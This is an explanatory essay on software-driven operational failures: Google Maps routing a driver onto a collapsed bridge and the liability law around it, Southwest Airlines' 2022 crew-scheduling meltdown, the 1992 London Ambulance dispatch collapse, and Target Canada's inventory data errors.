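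A Hickory resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to tell Google that the bridge had washed away and that nobody planned to repair it, and she wrote again in November. Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge and because of Google*, reported that the court papers include an email from Google confirming that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that Google took no further action.

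Responsibility for the barriers was less clear. State troopers told reporters that barricades had once stood at the bridge and that someone had apparently removed them. Nothing blocked the road that night. The road was private. Its developers had never handed it over to the state, and their partnership had dissolved in 1994. WCNC Charlotte's *Father of 2 killed in crash on 'bridge to nowhere,' troopers say* reports that the state transport department said it had no authority over a private road, and the county said that counties do not maintain roads. It also reports that the federal disaster agency refused money for the bridge in 2013 because the road was private, and refused again in 2016 when the local congressman's office argued that public safety required it. Residents put up concrete barricades after Paxson died.

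In September 2023, his widow, Alicia Paxson, sued Google and the private owners she holds responsible for the bridge. Google expressed sympathy and said it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the suit.

### Three deaths near Bareilly

In November 2024 three men died near Bareilly, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, when their car drove off the broken end of a bridge into the Ramganga river. Floods had carried away part of the bridge. Police said the men had been following a navigation app whose map had not been updated.

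This bridge clearly belonged to the state's Public Works Department. Police opened a culpable homicide case against four of the department's engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official. The complaint accused the engineers of leaving the bridge without strong barricades or warning signs. Google said it was cooperating. Opening a case in India begins an investigation and does not establish guilt, and there appear to be no reports of a trial since. It is unclear whether anyone had told Google about the gap. If nobody had, the case against the company is weaker than the one in North Carolina, and the engineers look more responsible because they should have known the state of their own bridge.

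### Corrections that depend on users

People who know that a bridge is out usually live nearby and do not need directions, while strangers rely on the app. A "suggest an edit" button is meant to let residents report what they know, but it works only if an employee or an automatic check confirms the report and the company updates the map.

Companies have good reason to act at once on a report of a missing bridge, at least by warning drivers or sending them round, and to check it afterwards. Some caution is reasonable, because reports can be mistaken or malicious. A resident who dislikes through traffic, for example, might report an open road as closed. But wrongly closing a small bridge delays drivers by a few minutes, while wrongly leaving a collapsed one open may kill someone.

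The account given by Paxson's family suggests that a map correction may not take effect even when the company accepts it. The family's lawyers submitted their own edit ten days after he died, and Google replied that it had published the update. Yet in April 2023, the family says, the app was still sending drivers over the bridge on the route from the house where he had been to his home. Hiru News, relaying an American report, said the app showed the bridge as usable until a Thursday that was apparently in the week of the lawsuit. If that is right, the threat of damages led to a correction within days, after three years of user reports had failed to.

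The lawyers also argue that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. Nine years without a crossing, on the quickest way out of a housing development, would be much better evidence that a road is impassable than a few hours without a car, which can be normal on a quiet lane. A company could use such evidence to decide which reports to check first.

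Residents of Wingate, which like Hickory is in North Carolina, have also complained about ignored corrections. In WSOC-TV's *'Man could have died'*, they describe repeated attempts to stop Google from treating a private dead end as a through road. One said an ambulance kept reaching the dead end until neighbours led it round. Delivery drivers also sped across his farm on another private road. The station's reporter confirmed that Google Maps used both roads. One broadcast is not enough to establish how often companies ignore corrections, and companies do not publicise the ones they make promptly.

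### Routes for vehicles that do not fit

A map that is accurate for cars can still be dangerous for trucks. A car can pass under a bridge 12 feet above the road, but a truck 13 feet high can't. Some bridges and road surfaces also can't carry heavy vehicles. Software for commercial drivers stores these limits for each stretch of road, lets drivers enter their vehicle's height and weight, and excludes roads the vehicle can't use. An app made for cars may have neither the limits nor a place to enter the vehicle's size, so its quickest route may take a truck into a bridge that is too low.

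In Colorado in 2022, a truck carrying an excavator whose arm stuck up too high struck a bridge over a motorway, and falling concrete killed a woman in a car behind. No navigation app was involved. CBS News' *Northern Colorado jury awards $65M wrongful death verdict after bridge crash* reports that investigators blamed improper loading. A truck navigation system might not have helped, because it would have used whatever height the driver had entered, and someone would still have had to measure the load.

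### Product, service or speech

Under American law, what an injured person has to prove can depend on whether a digital map is treated as a product or a service. In many states the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence. If the map counts as speech, the First Amendment may protect the company as it protects a publisher.

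People who consider a map a product point out that a company makes it and distributes it to millions. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but includes software that people obtain and use in a similar way. Services fall outside the definition partly because a provider usually deals directly with each customer, which makes negligence easier to prove. That reasoning applies better to a plumber than to a phone app. In 1985 a federal appeals court held in *Brocklesby v. United States* that an aeronautical chart was a product and that its publisher could be liable even though the error came from the government's data.

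A navigation app is arguably a service rather than a product, because the provider calculates a new route for each request and constantly changes the data. That looks more like continuing work than the sale of a finished map.

Publishers can cite a 1991 decision of the same appeals court, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which concerned people who became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but it distinguished aeronautical charts because it thought they were more like a compass. Spoken driving directions are surely closer to a compass than to an encyclopedia. Companies also have a newer argument, because the Supreme Court has described a platform's algorithm as the platform's own "expressive product", as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes. But that case was about choosing which posts to show,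 and whether a bridge is standing is a question of fact rather than editorial opinion.

Section 230, a federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Google might invoke it as a separate defence if the faulty road data came from an outside source. The family could reply that Google calculated the route itself, and that the information from outside was the correction. Sanchez (2026), in a law journal note, argues that Section 230 does not bar product liability claims against internet companies. According to Chambers, courts are moving towards the view that it does not automatically protect a platform's design.

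Courts have also become more willing to let product claims against software proceed. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had become dependent on a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true, and a chatbot that talks with a child raises different questions from a map.

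Whether the map counts as a product matters less in the Paxson suit than one might expect, because North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases and the family would have to show fault either way. Top Class Actions lists the claims as negligence, gross negligence, and wilful and wanton conduct, with a demand for punitive damages. The family may have included the more serious claims partly because in North Carolina a victim's own carelessness can entirely defeat a claim for ordinary negligence, but not one for gross negligence. The family's best evidence is the pair of reports that Google acknowledged in 2020, which make it hard for the company to plead ignorance. Google's best answer is probably that whoever owned the bridge was closer to the danger and could have blocked the road. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported.

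### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The old directive, from 1985, covered movable goods and electricity, so courts had to decide case by case whether that included software. An injured person will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A free app can be covered if its maker supplies it commercially, for example in exchange for personal data.

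Several of the new rules would matter in a case like Paxson's. A manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a landowner's failure to put up a barrier, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can.

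The directive does not make clear whether a company is liable for an error on a map. Its preamble says that information is not a product, in line with a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company might argue that showing a collapsed bridge as open is the same kind of mistake. But the preamble also gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that the rules cover. It would be odd if a company were liable for wrongly reporting a traffic jam but not for failing to report a collapsed bridge, though a court will have to decide.

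A courier injured on a bad route could claim under the directive, but it does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the owner of a wrecked delivery van would have to rely on a contract or national law.

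## Dispatch systems that lost track of crews and vehicles

Airline crews and ambulances move all day, so dispatch software needs an up-to-date record of where they are each time it assigns one. Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews in December 2022, and the London Ambulance Service lost track of its ambulances in October 1992. Both were using conventional software and fell back on telephones and paper.

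After a winter storm, Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over Christmas and the New Year and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Other airlines recovered soon after the weather cleared, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown*, while Southwest struggled for days to match crews with aircraft.

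Two witnesses gave a Senate committee their explanations on 9 February 2023. The airline's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), said in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that a weather event had become a crew scheduling event by 24 December. The president of the pilots' union, Murray (2023), blamed years of neglect in testimony under the same title. Neither witness was neutral, because the union bargains with the airline over pilots' contracts and the airline had to answer to regulators and customers.

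### How an airline re-plans its crews

Southwest's crews generally work three-day assignments, called pairings, that start and end at one of eleven bases. A hypothetical Denver crew is due to fly to Phoenix on the first morning, go on to Oakland for the night and fly to Chicago the next day. If snow in Denver cancels the first flight, the flights out of Phoenix and Oakland have no crew, even when the weather there is clear.

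To repair this, dispatchers first decide which flights to cancel or delay. Schedulers then update each crew member's record, which has to show where the person is, how long they have been on duty and when they must rest. An optimiser searches for ways to cover the flights with the available people without breaking the limits on working hours. It may assign reserve crews, or send a crew as passengers to the city where an aircraft is waiting, which airlines call deadheading. The schedulers then tell the crews their new assignments. If the Denver crew can reach Oakland that evening, it can resume its old pairing and the second day's schedule doesn't have to change.

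By Murray's account, Southwest's dispatchers re-planned aircraft and passengers with a program called the Baker, which took little account of crews. Schedulers found pilots and flight attendants with a separate program, GE Aerospace's SkySolver, which solved for each group independently. The Baker could therefore keep a flight that SkySolver could not staff. On an ordinary bad day, people in the operations centre could presumably resolve such conflicts one at a time.

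### When cancellations outran the plan

The storm hit Southwest's two largest stations, Denver and Chicago Midway, at almost the same time. The airline cancelled nearly all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and nearly all its Midway flights from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well ahead of a storm, so that schedulers have to rebuild the crew pairings only once. It did this before Christmas, but the cold was worse than forecast, and Watterson said communication between the operations centre, the airports and the schedulers then got worse. The airline began cancelling flights a few at a time, shortly before departure. Murray said that by 22 December the schedulers had already built the next day's plans and had to start again.

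When crew changes arrive faster than schedulers can enter them, the optimiser works from outdated records. Suppose schedulers can enter 100 changes an hour and 150 arrive. After six hours the backlog is 300, and a new change waits three hours to be entered. If the airline then cancels a flight to Phoenix two hours before departure, the records will still show its crew on that flight until an hour after its scheduled departure. In the meantime the optimiser, however fast, may assign them to a flight leaving Phoenix. They won't be there, so the airline will have to cancel that flight at the last minute, which will add more changes to the queue.

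These numbers are invented, but Watterson described the same mechanism. Schedulers could not update individual assignments quickly enough, and without updated records the software could not reassign crews. He said the airline needed to add a function for working through a large backlog of broken pairings. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, told the news site Axios that the technology was working on problems "already in the past".

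### Telephones, pencil and paper

On 24 December the schedulers told the dispatchers that they could take no more inquiries. They were tracking crew members by hand and needed to speak to them to correct the records, but the errors in those records were causing more calls than the schedulers could answer. Crews who rang in spent hours on hold if they got through at all. Many were also looking for somewhere to sleep, because the airline's hotel booking system couldn't handle so many late changes.

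Crews also used up their legal working hours while waiting, so a pilot who had spent the day in a terminal might be in the right city but unable to fly. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the disruption.

On the night of 26 December, Watterson told staff that aircraft were available but that matching crews to them "could not be handled by our technology". Schedulers were doing it with pencil and paper, which was slow because they had to check where each crew member was, how tired that person was and what would happen to the rest of their pairing. The manual work also depended on the same information the software was missing.

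Plenty of pilots were available. According to Murray, between 1,000 and more than 2,500 a day were deadheading (flying as passengers), and one did only that for five days before the airline left him in Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from his base. Southwest flew 517 aircraft empty to reposition them and their crews, many on routes it had cancelled for passengers. Murray treats these flights as waste. Some were surely necessary, since a scattered network can recover only when people and aircraft get back to where they should be, but five days of deadheading for one pilot is hard to defend.

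Also on 26 December, the airline decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. Fewer flights meant fewer changes, which gave the schedulers time to find crew members, and on 30 December Southwest returned to a full schedule with few problems. Murray complains that the airline "cut with an axe", because almost all of the cancelled flights had a captain and a first officer. But those pilots were assigned on paper, and he also says that the crew lists were inaccurate, which weakens his evidence.

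The timing of the decision to cut the schedule is easier to criticise, because it came two days after the schedulers' message to the dispatchers. The people supervising the operation could see that it was failing and had the authority to shrink it. Doing so on Christmas Eve would have meant cancelling flights that might still have flown, which must have been unattractive, but each day of late cancellations left more to repair.

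### Did the software fail?

Watterson told the senators that the scheduling software "didn't stop working", while Murray called the scheduling processes and technology "1990s-era" and said their neglect was a cause of the meltdown. They disagree less about the facts than these statements suggest. Watterson conceded that the software lacked a function it needed. Murray acknowledged that other airlines had used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble, so his complaint is mostly about how Southwest connected it to other systems and supplied it with information.

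Jordan's position is harder to accept. A week before the hearing, he told Axios that the storm had pushed the technology past its limits but that this "wasn't a technology event". Watterson had blamed the technology fairly directly in his message of 26 December. Most likely, the software ran as designed, but it was designed to work from reasonably current records. Managers had chosen to rely on that software, two separate planning programs and telephone calls to keep the records current.

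They had also received warnings. The union says it had been raising the problem since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida left the airline unable to manage its crews, and it cancelled more than 2,200 flights at a cost of $75 million. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that he feared Southwest was one thunderstorm or one router failure away from a complete meltdown. His warning deserved more weight than one a union leader might give in any year, because Jordan told reporters that same month that the airline's growth had "got ahead of the tools that we have", and the 2021 failure had shown what could happen as a result.

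Critics suspected that the money had gone to shareholders. Members of the U.S. Senate (2023) noted in a letter that Southwest had paid over $1.8 billion in dividends and bought back over $11 billion of its shares between 2011 and 2020. Two weeks before the storm, it had announced another dividend of about $430 million. Watterson answered that the airline had always invested heavily in technology and would spend $1.3 billion on it in 2023. None of these figures shows how much went into crew scheduling. The speed of the software fix is more telling. About seven weeks after the storm, Watterson promised the senators that it would arrive the next day. If the airline could prepare the fix in seven weeks, it could probably have done so in the fourteen months between the Florida failure and the storm.

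### A penalty for poor customer service

The Transportation Department fined Southwest $140 million in December 2023 for how it treated passengers whose flights were disrupted. The fine was thirty times the department's previous record for a consumer protection case. Some callers got a busy signal because the airline's call centre was overloaded, and thousands of customers did not get prompt refunds. Southwest also failed to tell more than one million passengers promptly about cancellations, diversions or delays, according to the order as quoted by The Dallas Express.

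The department had been investigating whether Southwest sold an unrealistic schedule, which federal law treats as an unfair and deceptive practice. That question was much closer to the cause, but the department closed the investigation without a finding, explaining that it wanted quick relief for the public. The fine was not a penalty for bad scheduling software, and it does not show whether Southwest had been careless in planning its crews.

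Only a quarter of the $140 million was ever due in cash, and the airline did not have to pay all of that.

| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid to the Treasury in 2024 and 2025 | $24 million |
| Last cash instalment, replaced by a credit in December 2025 | $11 million |
| Offset for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme | $72 million |
| Credit for frequent-flyer points already given to passengers | $33 million |

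Southwest gives the $75 vouchers to passengers who arrive at least three hours late for a reason within the airline's control. The scheme runs until April 2027 and covers only future delays, so it does not compensate passengers for being stranded in 2022.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (5 December 2025) explains why the department waived the last $11 million Southwest owed. The airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including optimisers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third among the ten largest American airlines for both punctuality and completing its flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department argued that crediting such investment benefits travellers more than a payment to the government.

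That comparison favors the airline because the 2022 figures include the meltdown. Good performance in an ordinary month also doesn't show that an airline can recover from a mass cancellation. Watterson testified that Southwest had been completing 99.1 percent of its flights in the fourth quarter of 2022, a multi-year high, shortly before it had to cancel two-thirds of them. The airline also already had a strong reason to invest. Southwest estimated that the meltdown cost it more than $1.1 billion, as Durbin (2025) reported in *Trump administration waives part of a Biden-era fine against Southwest Airlines*. The cash it paid the Treasury is about 2 percent of that.

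Southwest contested the department's findings, according to ch-aviation. In its defence, it told the Senate that the storm was exceptional, that the cold had affected the hydraulics of jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles, and that it had more employees per aircraft than ever before. Watterson said the airline had accepted responsibility for every disruption between 24 December and 2 January, whatever the cause. It had reimbursed reasonable expenses such as hotels, meals and tickets on other airlines, and given each significantly affected passenger 25,000 points, worth roughly $300.

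Watterson said all this went beyond what the law required. The department replied, in effect, that the law had required much of it. When an airline cancels a flight for any reason, it must refund passengers who decline the alternative, and Southwest had promised in September 2022 to cover meals and hotels when a disruption was its own fault. Still, Southwest chose not to argue over which cancellations were due to snow, which could have taken months.

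The department's orders did not penalise any individual. On 3 February 2023, Southwest announced $8.8 million in stock options for seven senior executives, including Jordan and Watterson, while employees expected to lose some of their profit-sharing pay.

### London's ambulances

Thirty years earlier, London's ambulance service had launched a dispatch system that also depended on knowing where its crews were. The service was the largest of its kind in the world and took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which was responsible for the service, commissioned an independent inquiry, whose three members included the head of another ambulance service and a computer auditor. The authority published their findings as *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

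Under the old method, a call taker wrote the details on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. Another staff member looked for duplicates and passed the form to an allocator for one of three areas of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's location and activity. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

The new software proposed the nearest available ambulance and could send the job straight to a terminal in the vehicle. If the ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal without involving an allocator. In simple cases this might have cut the process from three minutes to less than one, and the inquiry supported the idea in principle. But the software needed almost perfect information about the position and status of every vehicle to choose well.

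The dispatch system lacked accurate information about crews and vehicles. Radio signals failed in some places, and the channels became overloaded when crews changed shifts. Crews reported their progress by pressing buttons, and under pressure they sometimes missed one or pressed them in the wrong order. Some took a different vehicle from the one the system had assigned. Because of an error in a formula, the software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet until somebody corrected the error in October 1992.

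### How managers reduced the staff's discretion

For months before the launch, staff had used parts of the system alongside paper, and could correct a vehicle's status by hand or override a poor proposal. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers took away most of the means of doing so when they removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators they had worked with. Allocators who had each known one part of London now covered all of it and were to use only the vehicles the software proposed.

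The loss of discretion was partly intentional. Ambulance stations and crews had been able to decide which vehicle to send, but managers regarded this as outdated and expected an impartial computer to end it. The inquiry called this belief "misguided or naive", because a crew could still send a different ambulance or fail to report its status. A radio conversation could clear up the resulting confusion under the old system, whereas the new software kept planning with the wrong location for the vehicle.

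### The loop

The first calls on 26 October caused little trouble because staff had time to deal with mistakes. As calls increased, the software had the wrong position or status for more vehicles. It sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent a distant one when another was closer. Each mistake left fewer vehicles listed as free for the next call. The software took longer to compare distant ambulances than near ones, so the shortage also slowed it down.

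Whenever a vehicle's reports didn't fit the expected sequence, the system produced an exception message. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the system again. Incidents that crews had already attended reappeared on the list of those waiting for an ambulance. The lists became so long that urgent items scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point somebody cleared the exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

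Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were already too few call takers to handle the calls, and the average ringing time reached about 10 minutes. Crews grew frustrated with bad assignments and angry bystanders, which may have led more of them to skip the buttons or take another vehicle. That put more wrong information into the system, which led to more bad assignments. The Independent reported that some ambulances took up to three hours to arrive.

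An instruction to keep radio conversations to a minimum let more data messages get through. But staff and crews no longer talked enough to catch wrong or duplicate assignments, which cancelled the benefit.

Managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy, but the inquiry found that the service had carried fewer patients than on an average October day and that calls, adjusted for repeats, were only 6 percent above average. The delays caused most of the extra demand. On 28 October the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that there had been too many calls, but she had to correct this four months later, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates.

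The inquiry criticised the computer system's design, which it said had "fatal flaws". It concluded that on those two days the system "did not fail in a technical sense" and did what its designers had intended. Southwest's claim sounds similar, but Southwest made it as a defence.

The service returned to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system did crash. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. The backup server did not take over because nobody had set it up for the version of the system that used printers. Staff listened to recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched entirely to paper. The switch caused little disruption because the control room was quiet at that hour and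 its staff knew the old method, two advantages that Southwest's schedulers lacked.

### The alleged deaths and the resignations

The ambulance workers' union said that the new computer had led directly to patients' deaths, and newspapers reported that as many as 20 people might have died. The inquiry replied that only a coroner could determine whether the system had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and none had found the service to blame for a death. Two cases were still outstanding, according to The Independent. The figure of 20 remained an allegation, but the coroners' findings do not prove that the delays killed nobody, because it is often impossible to say whether a patient would have lived if help had come sooner.

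John Wilby, the service's chief executive, resigned on 28 October, two days after the launch (Hansard, 1992). Jim Harris, the chairman of its board, announced his resignation when the inquiry reported in February 1993. He apologised to Londoners but pointed out that Wilby had been in charge and had endorsed the system.

That was partly fair. Wilby had set the budget and the deadline without discussing them with the board. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months for a ready-made system and considerably longer for a new one. The service ordered a new one and planned to have it fully working in January 1992, about eleven months after completing the specification. When the system launched in October, it still had 81 known faults. The ambulance service had classed 44 of them as likely to worsen the service to patients and two as more serious.

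But the board had approved the cheapest bid, about £700,000 below the next, apparently without asking why it was so low. Its members did not see a reference whose writer doubted that the software company, Systems Options, could deliver on time. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority had raised concerns throughout 1992 but accepted bland assurances from Wilby without ordering an independent review. The inquiry was fairly lenient towards Systems Options. It thought the company was out of its depth, but that no software house could have delivered a workable system on that timetable.

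Before any of this came out, managers had repeatedly accused ambulance crews of misusing the equipment on purpose. Five days before the launch, a junior health minister had called the problems "behavioural rather than technical". The inquiry found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse and thought that any misuse would have been only one cause among many. At Southwest, the vice-president of flight operations similarly sent a memo on 23 December 2022 blaming pilots' sick calls, fatigue and reluctance to work overtime. In both cases the people closest to the failure were the first to be blamed, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, though in London the blame soon moved to more senior people.

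The inquiry still wanted London to have a computerised dispatch system, but thought building one properly might take four years. It said the software should at first only suggest an ambulance, and a human allocator should decide. Call takers should be allowed to send the suggested ambulance themselves only after everyone trusted the software, and only if the ambulance was close by.

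## Automatic stock ordering at Target Canada

Software that orders stock needs accurate records of what is on the shelves, just as dispatch software needs accurate ambulance locations. When the American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013, its product records were so poor that shelves stood empty while its warehouses overflowed. By April 2015 it had closed all 133 of its Canadian stores. The software was conventional, with one program holding the product data, another forecasting sales and replenishing stock, and a third running the warehouses.

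No official inquiry appears to have studied the failure, so the evidence comes from court papers and journalism. In *Target Canada Co. CCAA*, Sandler (2015), one of the company's lawyers, conceded that the chain had often run out of important goods while holding too much of others. (The CCAA is the Canadian law that shields insolvent companies from their creditors.) Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* gives the fullest explanation of how this happened. He interviewed close to 30 former employees for the magazine Canadian Business a year after the chain sought protection from its creditors. All spoke anonymously, and some were presumably defending their own work. Target declined to discuss specific points.

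### When to reorder

Automatic replenishment begins with a forecast of daily sales. The software multiplies the forecast by the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods. It then adds safety stock, a reserve for busy days and late deliveries. The result is the reorder point, the stock level at which it is time to order more. The calculation is the same whether a clerk, a program or a language-model agent places the order.

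Suppose a shop sells 20 units a day, deliveries take 10 days (the lead time) and the safety stock is 50. It should reorder when stock falls to 20 × 10 + 50 = 250 units. It will sell 200 while it waits and still have 50 when the delivery comes. The lead time is a parameter, like the seconds allowed for a bus stop in Louisville. If somebody enters it as 5 days, the software reorders when stock falls to 20 × 5 + 50 = 150 units. Those units last 7.5 days, so the shop has nothing to sell for the 2.5 days before the delivery comes.

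Other mistakes fill the stockroom instead:

| What somebody enters | Reorder point | Stock when the delivery arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sales a day, 10 days (both correct) | 250 | 50 |
| Lead time of 5 days | 150 | none for the past 2.5 days |
| Lead time of 15 days | 350 | 150 |
| Sales of 40 a day | 450 | 250 |

A wrong stock count can be worse than any of these. If the record shows 300 units but the shelf is empty, no sales can bring the count down to the reorder point of 250, so the software never reorders.

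Target Canada's actual lead times were much longer than ten days for most goods. Sandler gives two weeks to two months for products from within the country, and three to six months for clothes and furnishings from overseas. If a lamp had a four-month lead time, a buyer who overestimated its sales by 20 a day could have 2,400 surplus lamps on the way by the end of that time.

One former employee told Castaldo that Target and some of its larger suppliers had also misunderstood each other about dates. Target gave the date it wanted goods at its warehouse, and the suppliers took it as the date to ship them. This has the same effect as entering a lead time that excludes transit. Target discovered the mistake only in 2014, though other former employees say it did limited harm.

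### Who placed the orders

Target Canada's staff wrote most of its orders to suppliers. According to Sandler, the software generated orders only in limited circumstances, for certain products with short lead times. When the chain collapsed, about 117 buyers were choosing the products and forecasting their sales, and 100 business analysts were working out how much stock the forecasts required and writing nearly all the orders. Automation mattered more in moving goods from the three warehouses to the stores. The warehouses filled with stock ordered from staff forecasts, and the software failed to clear it because it was working from bad data. This helps explain how the chain could have too much stock and too little at once.

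Target had bought forecasting software from JDA, but the software needed years of sales data, which the new chain did not have. For the opening, buyers used projections from the American headquarters in Minneapolis. A person familiar with those projections told Castaldo that they treated the Canadian stores like established American ones, although the new stores would have to win customers from rivals. The same person said that once the company had committed to 124 stores, it felt it had to assume that sales would be good. Some buyers asked suppliers for estimates, and the suppliers guessed that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the discount chain whose leases it had bought.

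Sandler writes that Target Canada decided its stock levels without input from its American parent. This is hard to reconcile with Castaldo's account of the opening, unless Sandler means only the later months that the suppliers' lawyers had asked about.

### Errors in 75,000 products

Before the opening, staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products into a database made by the software company SAP. Each product had dozens of fields, such as its dimensions, its barcode number and how many fitted in a case. Young assistants, many straight out of school, collected the details from suppliers and had little time or experience to question them. One former employee said nobody had told them the data had to be right. The database did not yet warn them of mistakes.

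Problems appeared in 2012, when the first orders went out. Products did not fit into shipping containers as expected, and customs codes were missing. Company investigators found product dimensions in inches instead of centimetres, or with width, height and length in the wrong order. They also found wrong currencies, vague descriptions, empty fields and many typing errors. They estimated that the product information was accurate about 30 percent of the time, compared with 98 or 99 percent in Target's American system.

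Castaldo does not explain whether the estimate counts fields or whole products. If each product had 50 fields and 97.6 percent of all entries were right, only about 30 percent of products would have no errors. Either reading means trouble for a warehouse, since one wrong field can be enough to stop a shipment, but the typing was far more accurate if the estimate counts whole products.

In autumn 2012 the investigators proposed that the whole merchandising division stop its normal work and check every entry by hand. Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, agreed at once. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries to confirm with suppliers. The planned "data week" took two weeks. Even over fourteen twelve-hour days, a buyer working alone would have had between five and eight seconds for each entry. Staff then sent the corrections to a Target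 office in India for loading, and former employees disagree about how many new errors the loading introduced. The exercise removed the worst mistakes, but departments were still running smaller checks the following year.

### From the database to the shelf

The errors spread because the other programs took their data from SAP. In one of Castaldo's examples, an employee orders 1,000 toothbrushes and records that they will come in ten boxes of 100, but the supplier sends four boxes of 250. The warehouse software has no record of such a shipment and cannot process it, so workers put it aside in a "problem area". Such mismatches happen in any warehouse, but they were alarmingly common at Target Canada. Some workers cut open crates and added or removed boxes until the contents matched the record.

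By autumn 2013 the three warehouses, with about four million square feet between them, were full. Lorries queued in the yards. The company rented extra storage but had trouble finding goods there.

In the stores, the replenishment software used the dimensions of each product and shelf to calculate when a shelf needed filling. If a box is 15 centimetres wide and someone enters its width in inches, as 6, the software will calculate that fifteen boxes fit across a 90-centimetre shelf that holds only six. Fisher switched the system off soon after the first three stores opened, and it stayed off until later that year. In the meantime, employees walked the aisles to see what was missing. Fisher had full authority to override the software, but the manual checks were slow and prone to errors too.

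Head office often saw products listed as in stock when the shelves were empty, and learned of the shortages from angry telephone calls. Store managers could see the gaps but do little about them. Sandler explains that stores had no say in what the company ordered or how much, apart from a few perishable goods such as dairy.

### The switched-off replenishment

In 2014 a small group of employees found another reason for the false records. The replenishment software had a function that signalled the warehouses to send more of a product when a store ran out. Business analysts could turn it off for individual products, and the system then did not report a missing product as out of stock. Some analysts had done this, and Castaldo's sources said they did it to improve their scores. Managers judged each analyst by the percentage of products in stock, and a vice-president would call analysts whose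 percentage was low.

Suppose an analyst looks after 100 products and 20 have run out, so the score is 80 percent. If the analyst turns off replenishment for those 20, the system reports no shortages and the score improves, but the warehouses get no signal to send more, so the shortage lasts longer.

There is fairly good evidence that the function was off for many products. When Mark Schindele, who had replaced Fisher, ordered it back on, the reported in-stock percentages were very low. The company then built a tool to monitor the setting and took control of it away from analysts for some products. The evidence of motive is weaker, because it comes from anonymous former employees and Castaldo quotes no analyst who admitted to cheating. Two people involved in the discovery say human error may have played a part, since the software was new to everyone. There were also legitimate reasons to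 turn the function off, such as when a seasonal product was ending. Sandler's description of the analysts' work does not mention the practice, but the suppliers had asked about other matters.

Castaldo also does not say how many analysts or products were involved, so it is impossible to say how many empty shelves this caused. It probably did not cause the first ones, because shoppers began complaining soon after the opening, when the company already knew its product data was poor.

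By then Target Canada had also installed a check that rejected bad entries, such as a barcode number one digit short, before they reached the database. Target's American system already had such checks. A former employee who worked on the Canadian check said a lack of time had delayed it until 2014.

### How much was the software's fault?

Target was short of time largely because of its property deal. In 2011 it agreed to pay about US$1.8 billion for the Zellers leases, and it would owe rent on the stores whether or not they were open. It planned to open 124 by the end of 2013. It gave itself roughly two years to get SAP running, although the Canadian grocer Loblaws had expected to need three to five years and had overrun by two. Target's managers thought they could go faster because they had no old data to convert.

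In February 2013 Fisher asked about a dozen senior staff whether the company was ready. Two expressed strong doubts about the timetable, but neither proposed a delay, and the others were confident. The company described its first three stores as a test of "operational readiness", yet it opened 21 more in the same month as those three, before it could fix the problems the test had revealed. With only ten stores, the same errors would have stranded much less stock and disappointed far fewer customers.

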